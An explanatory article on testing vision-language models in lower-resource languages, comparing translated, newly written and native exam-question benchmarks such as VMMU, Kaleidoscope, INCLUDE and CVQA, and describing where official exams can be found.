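# Testing vision-language models in lower-resource languages with native exam questions

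## Why most vision-language benchmarks are in English

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read charts, forms, road signs and photographed homework. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, given to many models in the same way. Most of these benchmarks are in English, so speakers of most other languages have little evidence about how well a VLM will work for them. One remedy is to build tests from real exam questions in other languages.

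*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,548 Vietnamese exam questions first released as ViExam, includes a question from Vietnam's driving-licence test. It shows two road signs and asks in Vietnamese whether mopeds may enter at sign 1, sign 2, or both. The right answer is both, but four models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all chose sign 2. The researchers suspect that the models go by the look of a sign and don't understand the traffic rule behind it. The question is multimodal in the strict sense, unlike a screenshot of a text-only question, because nobody can answer it without seeing the signs.

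The candidate picks from a fixed list, so the question is also multiple-choice, and a short program can mark it. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. It should be compared with the chance level, the average accuracy of random guessing. This is one in three with three options and one in four with four. In VMMU, the chance level is 33.2% for the driving questions and 25.9% for the whole collection. Ten models whose weights anyone can download averaged 44.5% on the driving questions, only 11 points above chance.

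### What makes a language low-resource

A lower-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets (collections of examples with correct answers attached), however many people speak it. Dang and colleagues call Vietnamese low-resource, for example, although it has nearly 100 million speakers.

The most common scale of language resources comes from Pratik Joshi and colleagues, who in 2020 sorted the world's languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and how many labelled datasets each has. Class 5 contains English, Chinese, Spanish and a handful of others, while class 0, the "left-behind" languages, contains the great majority. Vietnamese is in class 4 with Dutch and Korean, so by this scale it is well supplied with data.

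Many authors merge the six classes into high, mid and low, which makes it unclear where some languages belong. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda et al., 2025), an exam collection in 18 languages, marks Persian, Serbian, Croatian and Hungarian as high-resource in its table of languages but lists them among the low- and mid-resource languages in its text.

The disagreement over Vietnamese arises because the language has plenty of text but little text paired with images. Dang and colleagues checked five earlier benchmarks for Vietnamese exam questions. One had none, and only 116 of the 33,742 questions in the other four include an image as input. The largest, VNHSGE, has 19,300 questions from the national graduation exam, but its makers converted every image to text while preparing the data. Joshi's classes count text, so they don't reflect this shortage. *Benchmarking Vision Language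 Models on German Factual Data* (Peinl and Tischler, 2025) reports that VLMs support even German, a class 5 language, considerably less well than English.

### Counting the tests

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is perhaps the visual benchmark that model developers cite most often. It has about 11,500 college-level questions in English from 30 subjects, with many kinds of image. *MMMU-Pro*, a harder version released in 2024, is also in English. It leaves out questions that a model could answer from the text alone and offers up to ten options instead of four, which lowers the accuracy expected from random guessing from 25% to about 10%. It also adds a format in which the model receives the whole question, including the text, as one image.

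*MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test of mathematics with figures. Of its 6,141 questions, 6.57%, or about 400, are in languages other than English, including Chinese and Persian. That is too few to say much about any one language. Lu and colleagues probably included these questions incidentally, since they drew most of the test from 28 existing datasets.

After English, Chinese is clearly the most common language for these benchmarks, probably in large part because companies in China, such as Alibaba with its Qwen models, build some of the leading VLMs. Peinl and Tischler found that few general visual benchmarks exist in more than one language, and that those few concentrate on English and Chinese. Chinese also has its own counterpart of MMMU, called CMMMU.

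*Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (Manea and Libovický, 2025) gives the fullest count of multilingual visual tests, with 23 released between 2020 and 2025. By its figures, the median test covers ten languages, and 16 tests cover languages whose native speakers make up less than a third of the world's population. Only five include any language from classes 0 and 1. The table shows six of the 23.

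| Benchmark | Content | Languages | Images | Share of world population (native speakers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xMMMU | MMMU questions in translation | 7 | 300 | 18.0% |
| M3Exam | exam questions | 9 | 3,100 | 21.4% |
| EXAMS-V | exam questions | 11 | 1,200 | 22.6% |
| CVQA | everyday culture | 31 | 5,200 | 40.9% |
| ALM-bench | heritage, customs, architecture | 99 | 3,000 | 59.9% |
| MVL-SIB | matching pictures to topics | 199 | 70 | 70.2% |

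MVL-SIB covers 199 languages, the most of any benchmark in the survey, but its 70 images are among the fewest. Manea and Libovický consider this too few to represent the world. Only M3Exam and EXAMS-V consist of exam questions collected from different countries.

Multilingual benchmarks often have too few questions in each language. *HinTel-AlignBench* (2025), a benchmark for Hindi and Telugu, notes that *MaXM*, which has questions about photographs in seven languages, contains fewer than 300 per language. AyaVisionBench has about 135 per language. With 135 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of sampling error of about eight percentage points either way, so a test of that size can miss a model's sizeable weakness in one language or suggest a weakness that does not exist.

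### What laboratories report

Most new models come with a technical report, and outsiders learn about the model largely from the benchmarks in it. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of Qwen-VL, Gemma (Google) and SmolVLM (Hugging Face) usually include suites that combine general questions about pictures, text reading, charts and documents. Most available benchmarks of these kinds are in English.

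The one notable multilingual exception is xMMMU. According to Manea and Libovický, the reports on Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3-VL, all from 2024 and 2025, include scores on it, so these laboratories' multilingual results cover images as well as text. But the visual part is small. xMMMU consists of 300 questions from MMMU, which OpenAI's GPT-4o translated into six languages, and with so few questions the sampling error is nearly six points either way.

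The same survey compares this with the languages that developers train on or advertise. Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL on text in 119 languages but has not fully disclosed results by language. PALO's developers describe its performance as balanced across its ten languages but give no detailed figures. Maya's developers trained it on images and text in eight languages but evaluated it only on English visual benchmarks.

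Meta has been more careful, officially supporting questions about images only in English for the image-reading version of Llama 3, even though the training data included seven other languages. Vietnamese and Hindi users at least know that Meta doesn't promise support for image questions in their languages. Developers of many models claim support for more than 100 languages, but most benchmarks test between 4 and 30, so nobody has checked the claim on images for most of those languages.

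### Why English keeps its lead

Most vision-language benchmarks are in English partly because researchers usually build English models first and multilingual ones later. Google released BERT, an influential English language model, in late 2018. LXMERT, which added images, followed in the summer of 2019, and the first comparable model for images and several languages came a year after that. Manea and Libovický describe this as the normal sequence. Benchmarks are developed in the same order, and most multilingual ones are based on an English original.

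Dataset makers also tend to cover their own languages. MMMU came mostly from universities in the United States and Canada, and MathVista from UCLA, the University of Washington and Microsoft Research. The same thing happens outside the English-speaking world. *PaMuk-Bench* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, 2026) produced Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian versions of 10,200 short English texts, nearly all of them photo captions. All six are languages of countries where its authors' institutions are based (Algeria, Denmark, France, India, Italy and Romania). Romanian got the most thorough treatment, with a person reviewing every sentence, because the team had the most annotators for it. VMMU likewise depended on three Vietnamese co-authors to check each question. Salazar and colleagues note that dataset creators remain predominantly Western, and they recruited contributors from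 20 countries to get around this.

Another obstacle is the cost of skilled native speakers. To reduce their work, Gheorghe and colleagues had three translation programs each translate every sentence twice, once from English and once from the checked Romanian. They accepted a sentence without human review only if at least three of the six results were identical. This spared the annotators 29% of the sentences in French and Italian, 27% in Danish, 19% in Arabic and 9% in Hindi. Gheorghe and colleagues attribute the larger savings to those languages being related to English or Romanian. In all, people still had to correct or translate 49,505 of 61,200 sentences.

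The rule was strict, so less human work may be needed than the results suggest. When the Romanian annotators reviewed the same 100 sentences, any two of them chose identical wording only 42% of the time, so many of the rejected machine translations were probably good enough. Still, machine translation helped least in Hindi and Arabic, and these texts were only one line long. An exam question with formulas, answer options and labels inside a diagram takes more work to translate.

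The evidence on the supply of digitised material is more mixed. Kaleidoscope's 2,000 questions in Portuguese and 126 in Nepali suggest a shortage in lower-resource languages, but it also has 1,000 image questions in Telugu, which it classes as low-resource, against 381 in French and 361 in German. The number of questions in a language seems to depend on whether an exam authority publishes its exams and whether a contributor looks for them. Vietnam had tens of thousands of digitised exam questions before anyone built a proper visual test from them, because nobody had kept the pictures.

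Baiamonte and colleagues report that multilingual text is now widely available, but comparable data with images remains limited in size, language coverage or consistency. Restrictive terms of use also rule out some of the existing data.

Lastly, laboratories need scores they can compare with earlier ones. To show that a new model beats the last one, a laboratory has to test both on the same benchmark, and the image benchmarks already in use are mostly in English. The need for comparison also influences researchers who study other languages. Peinl and Tischler chose the models for their German study partly by their standing on a public leaderboard that averages popular benchmarks. Baiamonte and colleagues built their multilingual test by translating five widely used English ones. Gheorghe and colleagues told their annotators to put fidelity to the English text above correctness in the target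 language, so that the human judgments attached to the English originals would still apply. Nobody has measured how strongly the need for comparison affects the choice of benchmarks, but without it, it is hard to explain why several laboratories share a multilingual score based on 300 translated MMMU questions.

The make-up of the teams seems to be the most important of these causes. When groups with native speakers have worked on a language, as with Vietnamese and Romanian, they have found the material and covered the cost.

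### What users lose

Users can run into a model's weaknesses even when no benchmark tests for them. Peinl and Tischler showed models photographs of animals familiar in Germany, such as magpies and chamois, and asked for their names. Llama 3.2 Vision got 59.3% right when asked in English and 28.1% when asked in German about the same pictures. Models could often give the English or scientific name but not the German one. Across all six categories in the study, which included cars and supermarket products, asking in German lowered accuracy on the German pictures by only 3.9 points on average, so an average over many tasks can hide a failure that a particular user will run into.

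A buyer who relies on English scores can also choose the wrong model. In the same study, Llama 3.2 Vision ranked first with English prompts and international pictures but fourth with German prompts and German pictures, four points behind Qwen 2.5 VL. The margins are small, but a German school or company that relied on the English ranking would not have picked the model that did best on German material.

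Dang and colleagues have in mind Vietnamese-speaking parents who want help explaining homework and citizens who need to understand an official form. These users may have read that the best models win gold medals at mathematics olympiads, but on VMMU the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 86.3%. This is well above the 66.5% the researchers estimate for the average high-school student but well below the best candidates' 99.6%, and they judge it too low for tutoring or automatic marking. Newer models probably do better, but only a Vietnamese test can show by how much, or whether they have learned which road signs a moped may pass.

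Developers are also worse off, because they cannot easily fix a fault they have not found. When Gheorghe and colleagues tested existing models on captions and image search in their six languages, the models did clearly worse than in English. Further training on examples in each language closed most of the gap.

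## Choosing between translated, newly written and native exam questions

A team that wants to test a VLM in Lithuanian can translate an existing test (usually an English one), ask Lithuanian speakers to write new questions, or collect questions that Lithuanian examiners wrote for their own candidates. These options differ in cost, and the scores they produce mean different things. Much of the research on this choice uses text-only tests, but most of its findings should hold for questions with pictures, which also contain wording that someone has to translate or write.

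### Translating an existing test

Machine translation is by far the cheapest option. MuBench, a set of well-known English tests in translation, has 3.9 million items in 61 languages, according to *Recovered in Translation* (2026). Translation also produces a parallel benchmark, with the same questions in every language. If a model scores 80% in English and 60% in Lithuanian, the gap can't be due to a harder Lithuanian exam.

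The comparison is only fair if the translations are equally good, and often they aren't. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, audited five English tests machine-translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. In one of them, HellaSwag, the model has to pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. Of its 10,042 questions, 327 had empty answer options in at least one language, apparently because DeepL mishandled options that were sentence fragments. Exam questions often have such options. Fragments can also cause grammatical errors, because an option that completes a sentence needs the right ending in a language such as Ukrainian. *Recovered in Translation* describes mismatched endings in Ukrainian in a collection whose makers translated questions and answers separately.

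The audit also used a program that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. German, Danish and Swedish scored about 0.87, Greek and Estonian 0.77, and Latvian 0.75. Some of that gap may exist because the program is less accurate in Latvian. If the Latvian translations are in fact worse, a model's low Latvian score partly reflects bad questions, and readers can't tell this from the score.

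People can correct translations, but this takes time and money. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) started with MMLU, a text-only English test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They translated it into 41 languages with Google Translate and asked native speakers to review part of the result. The reviewers changed 36.9% of the questions they checked. Paid professionals changed 38.5% and volunteers only 17.7%, which Singh and colleagues attribute to differences in time and resources, so the 36.9% is a rough guide to how many translations had problems.

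The evidence on how much machine translation lowers scores is mixed. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tested 11 models on the same questions in human and machine translation. Every model did worse on the machine translations, losing between 2% and 34% of its score. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) found no loss with newer models. Claude models averaged 92.3% on official human translations and 92.8% on Google's machine translations, and GPT-5.1 averaged 89.5% and 90.1%.

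The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement. MultiLoKo's questions have short factual answers, such as a name or a year. A model's answer counts as right only if it matches the expected one word for word, so a clumsy translation of a name can ruin a question. Sapenov and Savelka used multiple-choice questions, many about a passage that the model could reread. Their test is also small, with 25 questions, and easy, with both models scoring over 99% on the easiest ones, so it would detect only a large effect.

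### Wording that changes the model's answer

An accurate translation can still read differently from text originally written in the language, and researchers call these differences translation artefacts. Peinl and Tischler warn that they can shift a question's meaning and change its correct answer from yes to no. They cite *Translation Deserves Better* (Park and colleagues, 2024), which describes a different problem, in which the correct answer stays the same but the model's answer changes. In its example, the question is whether the animals in a picture are all of the same species. The model LXMERT answered the original English question correctly but got it wrong when given an English translation of the Korean version, although the meaning was the same.

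Park and colleagues studied the common shortcut of machine-translating questions into English for a model that works best in English. To isolate the effect of wording, they also translated English questions into another language and back. Twelve models averaged 56.9% on the original questions and 50.4% on the back-translated ones. Training the models on back-translated text raised the latter score to 52.8%, which suggests that unfamiliar phrasing caused part of the loss. Mistranslation presumably caused some of the rest.

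They then had two Korean speakers check 200 translated questions, and more than 60% had no crucial translation error. This figure probably overstates how often models fail on well-translated questions, because the sample included only questions that a model trained on human text got wrong and the same model trained on machine-translated text got right. Both models would usually have gotten a badly translated question wrong, which would have kept it out of the sample.

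The models date from 2019 to 2023, and the translations were into English, whereas a benchmark maker translates from English. Newer models were trained on far more varied text and probably cope better, as Sapenov and Savelka's results suggest. This may not hold for lower-resource languages, because the models were trained on less text of any kind in them.

### Questions about somebody else's country

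Even a perfect translation of an American law question tests knowledge of American law. Singh and colleagues measured how much of MMLU has this problem. They took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and showed each question to at least three annotators. The annotators marked whether a person would need knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect to answer it. The researchers called a question culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators marked the same kind of knowledge as necessary, and culturally agnostic otherwise.

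By this measure, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. Western cultures accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and about three quarters of those labels concerned the United States. The share of culturally sensitive questions was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science, technology and mathematics.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on all 2,850 questions and compared that ranking with the rankings on only the agnostic or only the sensitive questions. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. In Ukrainian, 13 of the 14 models changed rank. Singh and colleagues conclude that translated MMLU distorts rankings and recommend reporting results for the two groups separately.

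The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the role of culture. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can hardly differ much from the overall ranking. The sensitive group is smaller, which makes its ranking noisier, and 82% of its questions come from the humanities and social sciences, compared with 29% of the agnostic questions. A model that is good at history and poor at chemistry would rank higher on the sensitive questions even if culture played no part.

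Hupkes and Bogoychev compared translated questions with local ones more directly. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote 500 questions per language about topics well known locally, and human translators translated the English questions into the other 30. A model's scores on the two sets differed by as much as 22 points in some languages, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. They suggest that translated tests may therefore be good enough for comparing models, but less suitable for deciding which languages need work. However, their 11 models had average scores from 2.5% to 34.4%, and gaps that large make a ranking hard to change, so the order of models closer in strength could well differ between the two sets.

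### International school tests

One way to avoid American content is to start from a test designed for many countries. The best known is PISA, in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds in over eighty countries on reading, mathematics and science. The OECD checks whether questions will translate well and reconciles the different versions. Benchmark makers usually lack the resources to take nearly this much care.

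Sapenov and Savelka used these official versions. They needed multiple-choice questions without pictures in as many languages as possible, and the OECD publishes only some of its questions, so they had 25 questions in 43 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% in English and 88.0% in Greek, a difference of three questions. Official translation gives excellent questions, but only in small numbers, and hardly anyone else can produce it.

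*PISA-Bench* (Haller, Barth and colleagues, 2025) uses 122 PISA questions with pictures, drawn from English test papers of 2012 and earlier and translated into Spanish, German, Chinese, French and Italian. GPT-4, not the OECD, made the translations, and one native speaker per language checked 50 in each. The share without errors ranged from 76% in Spanish to 88% in French, and the checkers found no critical mistakes.

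Of the 12 multilingual models tested, 10 did worse outside English, by 1.4 to 8.4 points on average. Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 69.4% in English to 58.2% in German, while the largest Gemma 3 model rose from 60.5% to 63.9%. With 122 questions, each score has a standard error of about four points, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence, and the drop across ten models is better evidence.

PISA-Bench has other weaknesses. Haller and colleagues left the pictures in English to keep the versions comparable, so a model answering a German question about a chart still reads English labels. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the model can read German labels, as a German pupil's homework would require. They also used OpenAI models to translate the questions, supply missing answer options and mark the answers, and then tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which lost only 3.8 points outside English. This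 may partly explain the small loss, since models tend to favour text they produced themselves. Singh and colleagues chose Google Translate over a language model for that reason. All six languages in PISA-Bench are also rich in data, so it can't show how models perform in a lower-resource one.

### Writing new questions

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is a visual test of 10,374 multiple-choice questions on 5,239 images, covering 31 languages and 30 countries. Its contributors were fluent speakers who knew the local culture, and most had lived in the country for over 16 years. They chose pictures of everyday subjects such as food, landmarks, sports and celebrities, preferably their own photographs, since private photos are unlikely to be in a model's training data. For each picture they wrote up to three questions that nobody could answer without looking at it. A second person from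 the same country and language checked every question.

Romero and colleagues kept costs down by offering co-authorship to contributors with at least 100 approved questions. MultiLoKo used hired workers instead. One group wrote the questions, another company's staff reviewed them, and two more people answered each question to check that it had a single correct answer.

CVQA also includes a manual English translation of every question, so a researcher can ask about the same Mongolian photograph in Mongolian and in English. LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, averaged 49.6% in English and 35.5% in the local languages, while GPT-4o scored 75.4% and 74.3%. Both models are from 2024 or earlier, and the results suggest that even then a strong model could do almost as well in the local languages as in English.

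Models can do better on text questions about local facts in the local language than in English. In MultiLoKo, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about six points higher in the local language, presumably because it had learned those facts from local text.

Peinl and Tischler's German study varied the language of the question and the origin of the picture separately, so their effects can be compared. Asking in German lowered the models' scores by only a few points, slightly more on international pictures (6.0) than on German ones. Using German pictures instead of international ones lowered scores by about 13 points, with gaps of 56 points for celebrities and 41 for sights. Peinl and Tischler acknowledge that some of the Germans pictured were fairly obscure, and they had no human scores for comparison. Still, translating a test built around American pictures into German would have missed most of this drop.

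How much knowledge newly written questions require can depend on who writes them. In CVQA, some teams mostly asked for the name of a dish or a building, while others asked questions that needed deeper knowledge. Romero and colleagues therefore warn that comparing scores between countries may be unfair. With the minimum of 200 questions for each country-language pair, a score also has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

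OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a more expensive approach. In IndQA, 261 Indian experts, among them journalists, scholars and a chess grandmaster, wrote 2,278 questions on subjects such as food, law, literature and religion. The questions are in ten Indian languages, English, and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The announcement mentions no images, so IndQA appears to test only text. The answers are open-ended. For each question, an expert listed what a good answer should include or avoid and weighted each point, and a model checks the reply against the list.

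For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it makes the score hard to interpret. A model that scores 40% might handle nearly everything an ordinary user asks, because OpenAI removed the easier questions. The selection also puts OpenAI's own models at a disadvantage against competitors. OpenAI also warns that the questions differ between languages and that IndQA is not a ranking of language ability.

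Despite these problems, local questions seem to match users' experience better than translated ones. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that localised tests scored 0.68 for agreement with local people's judgments, compared with 0.47 for translated tests.

### Collecting native exams

Native exams save a team the expense of writing questions. Salazar and colleagues looked for questions written in the original language by subject experts such as teachers, and used no translations. This approach avoids translation artefacts and provides questions that fit the local curriculum, but the team still has to find the exam papers, get permission to use them and turn them into clean data.

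Exams also come with a human standard, which translated and newly written tests usually lack. A licensing exam has a pass mark, and school exams have the results of real candidates. Dang and colleagues used such results to compare Gemini 3 Pro with Vietnamese pupils.

The drawback of native exam questions is that every country examines different things. In Kaleidoscope, Hindi has questions from 12 subjects and Portuguese from 11, while eight of the 18 languages have only one. Difficulty varies as well. Peinl and Tischler point out that in EXAMS-V, GPT-4V scored 29.3% on the English exams and 60.3% on the French ones, which doesn't mean that it knew French better.

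Native exams also vary in how much local knowledge they test. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label questions from tests in five Nordic and Baltic countries, following Global MMLU's criteria for cultural sensitivity. On a sample of 500 questions, its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators 90.6% of the time. In the Danish citizenship and residence tests, 95.4% of questions were labelled culturally sensitive. Skolprov combines the Swedish university entrance exam with licensing exams for doctors, dentists and other health workers, which cover subjects such as anatomy that differ little between countries. Only 14.3% of its questions were labelled culturally sensitive, about half the share in translated MMLU.

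The main purpose of their study was to find out whether a translated test can replace a native one. They gave 29 models seven native tests, along with MMLU translated by DeepL into the same languages, and compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if both tests put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they do so for only half the pairs. Agreement was highest for native exams whose content overlapped with MMLU, with a tau of 0.89, or about 94% of pairs in the same order. It was lowest for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, with a tau of 0.51, or about 75% of pairs.

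High agreement alone can mislead, since a large, capable model tends to do well on any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether translated scores helped predict native ones after accounting for a model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. The translated scores explained a further 12.8% of the differences between models on Skolprov but added nothing significant for SwedishFacts. Of the other five tests, three showed a robust benefit and two a marginal one. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven without answer options, so its format may explain part of the result. But the pattern fits what Singh and colleagues found about subjects, and it makes sense that a translated American test should predict scores in medicine better than it predicts knowledge of Swedish celebrities.

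### Which questions to use

Evaluators who want to know whether a model is good enough for a particular country should use native exam questions from that country. The exams should be close to the intended use, such as school-leaving papers for a tutoring company or the driving theory test for a driving school. The model's score can then be compared with the pass mark or with real candidates' scores. If people will use the model for things that no exam covers, such as identifying local food or public figures, the test should also include newly written questions with local pictures. A translated test may rank models correctly, at least in science and medicine, but it can't show whether even the best one would pass the local exam.

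A parallel benchmark, which asks the same questions in each language, can show whether a model loses ability when the language changes. Native exams can't show this because their questions change along with the language. Mathematics and science are the safest subjects for translation, since few of their questions depend on culture. Native speakers should review every translation, and the labels inside the pictures need translating too, as in PM4Bench and some other parallel tests with images.

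The English version matters as much as the translations. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models that fail questions in multilingual tests have usually understood the language but can't solve the problem. A wrong answer in Lithuanian is therefore weak evidence of poor Lithuanian. Stronger evidence comes from questions that the model repeatedly gets right in English and wrong in Lithuanian, provided the translation is sound.

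A team that needs both answers can start with native exam questions and have people translate them into English, much as CVQA's contributors did with their own questions. The native score measures how well the model does on the country's own exam, and the gap between the two scores measures how much of any shortfall comes from the language. This costs more than either test alone, and translation artefacts may lower the English scores a little, so the gap could look smaller than it is. For a single country it is probably the best use of a limited budget, because the questions only have to be translated into English, the language for which reviewers are easiest to find.

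## Finding official exams and choosing which to collect

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), a large text-only collection, contains questions from school and university exams, licensing exams for professions such as law and medicine, and tests for regional licences, such as those for driving a car or a boat. Recruitment exams for the civil service are another source of native questions.

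### What each kind of exam offers

School-leaving and university-entrance exams cover the most subjects, and their level is clear because pupils of about the same age sit them. Education ministries and exam boards set most of them. Kaleidoscope, the 18-language collection by Salazar and colleagues, has questions from Brazil's national school exam (ENEM), the Dutch central exams and JEE Main, an entrance test for Indian engineering colleges.

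Some school exams also come with results from large numbers of pupils. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) pairs questions from Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability with the combined answers of about 900,000 pupils. Researchers can use such data to compare models with pupils on both average scores and the mistakes they make.

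School exams in history and religion need some care. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) warn in *INCLUDE-2.0*, the successor to INCLUDE, that the official answer may be one authority's view of a disputed event. A model that gives another defensible answer then loses the mark.

Civil-service exams are closer to office work, so they would suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help with administrative tasks. *EuraGovExam* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) collects untranslated recruitment exams from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the European Union, covering 17 professional domains. But recruitment exams rank applicants for a limited number of posts, so they may have no fixed pass mark.

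Exams for doctors and engineers mostly test knowledge that differs little between countries, as the Swedish licensing exams in Skolprov showed, so they are some of the best native material for comparing languages. Kaleidoscope has questions from GATE, an Indian exam for engineering graduates, and from a Flemish exam for future physicians, including a question about a graph of human hearing. Law exams are much less suitable for comparison because the right answer can differ between countries.

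Driving tests have many pictures and an official pass mark, but the rules they test are also local. Romanou and colleagues call questions about such rules "region-conditional", meaning that the right answer can differ from place to place. INCLUDE-2.0 has Spanish questions from 20 countries, and one about speed limits can't be answered without knowing which country it comes from, so the prompt names the country.

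### One country's exams: Vietnam

*ViExam* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), the first version of VMMU, took 1,941 of its 2,548 questions from five school subjects: geography (481), mathematics (456), physics (361), biology (341) and chemistry (302). These questions come from the national high-school graduation exam, sample papers issued by the Ministry of Education and Training, and mock exams set by provincial education departments.

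The team used a program to download the exam papers from two Vietnamese educational websites that host papers from all three sources, rather than collecting them from each body. Question-bank sites like these save a lot of searching, but their copies can contain errors, so a team should compare a sample with the official originals where it can. One of the sites, VnDoc, also supplied 240 IQ-test questions, for which Dang and colleagues name no exam authority.

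Vietnam's Ministry of Transport maintains an official bank of 850 driving questions, 250 for motorcycles and 600 for cars. For ViExam, Dang and colleagues kept the 367 multiple-choice questions that include a picture. To pass the real test, a motorcycle candidate needs 21 of 25 answers right (84%), while a car candidate needs 32 of 35 (91.4%) and must make no mistake on the questions marked as critical. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 74.7% of the picture questions right. It would probably have failed both tests, although a real test also includes questions without pictures.

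For the school subjects, Dang and colleagues had pupils' average scores from the national graduation exam, ranging from 62.8% in biology to 71.9% in geography. These averages are only a rough standard for the models because the pupils answered whole papers, including the text-only questions that ViExam leaves out, while the models also answered questions from sample and mock papers. The team had no human averages for the driving and IQ questions.

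A national collection can also separate local from general knowledge. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of expert-level Korean questions with images, has a subset that tests knowledge specific to Korea. Models' accuracy was up to 13.4% lower on these questions than on the others.

### Collecting from many countries

Collecting exams in dozens of languages takes many native speakers. For INCLUDE, native speakers and regional associations helped find 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 44 languages and 52 countries. About 60% of the questions were new, and the rest came from existing benchmarks in Arabic, Chinese, Turkish, Persian, Vietnamese and several European languages.

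Romanou and colleagues focused on licensing exams and on the humanities and social sciences, where local knowledge matters most. They classed only 34.4% of INCLUDE's questions as independent of region. The native speakers who checked the questions removed any that referred to images or tables, so INCLUDE can't test how well a model uses pictures. It did show that usable exams exist in many languages.

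Kaleidoscope, which includes questions with pictures, followed in 2025, and several researchers worked on both projects. Salazar and colleagues sent out an open call for contributions through research communities around the world. Most of the contributors were independent researchers in the open-science community of Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. The contributors came from 20 countries on four continents and searched government websites, question banks and other public collections. They had guidelines on which kinds of exam and question to look for. Two people then checked each exam independently, and it went into the collection only if both approved it.

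The collection has 20,911 questions in 18 languages and 14 subjects, from exams in 18 countries. About 55% come with an image. The team included text-only questions so that researchers could compare a model's results with and without images. Contributors also labelled each image as either essential or merely useful, so some of the 55% may be answerable without the image.

An open call can turn up exams that a small central team would miss, but the collection then depends on who answers. German and French each have only one subject in Kaleidoscope. The published German example comes from an amateur radio exam and counts as engineering. The French one comes from the Mathematical Kangaroo, a competition that many countries hold with largely the same questions. The French score therefore measures only mathematics, and some of the French questions may be translations, although the collection was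 meant to avoid translated questions.

INCLUDE-2.0 has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, but like the first version it is text-only. It offered contributors either co-authorship or money. The basic rate was 50 to 70 cents per question, rising with the number delivered. Contributors earned another five cents per question if they had to parse the exam by hand, and 10% more in total if they covered at least three subjects. At these rates, 1,000 hand-parsed questions from three subjects cost $770. The bonus for covering several subjects seems a sensible way to broaden the questions in languages that have only one subject. A project collecting picture questions could copy it, probably at a higher rate because of the extra work.

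### Where the supply runs short

Kaleidoscope's counts are a poor guide to how many exam questions exist in each language. Portuguese, Serbian, Persian, Hindi, Ukrainian and Telugu have exactly 1,000 image questions each, which suggests that the team capped the number. Portuguese, Serbian and Persian also have exactly 1,000 text-only questions each. The other 12 languages have fewer image questions, including English, which has 814 even though English exams are plentiful.

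The table compares some of these counts with the number of text-only questions in INCLUDE-2.0.

| Language | Image questions in Kaleidoscope | Subjects in Kaleidoscope | Text-only questions in INCLUDE-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1,000 | 11 | 1,294 |
| Persian | 1,000 | 5 | 24,102 |
| Serbian | 1,000 | 1 | 1,412 |
| Telugu | 1,000 | 1 | 11,237 |
| Lithuanian | 340 | 6 | 682 |
| Arabic | 191 | 10 | 9,459 |
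| Croatian | 162 | 1 | 2,369 |
| Nepali | 126 | 1 | 1,316 |

Nepali has about ten times as many text-only questions in INCLUDE-2.0 as image questions in Kaleidoscope, and Arabic has about 50 times as many. So exams exist in both languages, but either few of their questions have pictures or nobody has yet extracted the ones that do. A language can also have many questions but little variety, as with Serbian, whose 2,000 questions all come from one subject.

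M3Exam, the earlier collection in nine languages, had the same problem, since only about 23% of its questions need an image. *Centurio* (2025), a study of what makes VLMs good at many languages, uses only M3Exam's image questions and leaves out Swahili and Javanese because they have too few. Salazar and colleagues also say that many languages are missing from Kaleidoscope because of a lack of suitable exams and annotators.

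### Languages in which nobody sits a science exam

Some languages have no science exams to collect. Many African countries use English, French or Arabic as the language of education, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025). Rwanda switches to English after primary school, so there is probably no secondary-school chemistry exam in Kinyarwanda. Secondary pupils in Nigeria and Ghana also take science exams in English.

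Nigeria and Ghana have exams in their own languages. INCLUDE-2.0 covers 32 African languages, including 13 from Nigeria and six from Ghana. Its largest subject area across all 91 languages is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, compared with 17,067 in biology and 7,731 in chemistry. African-language exams probably account for a good part of the 28,000, since a pupil who learns chemistry in English may still study Yoruba or Twi as a subject.

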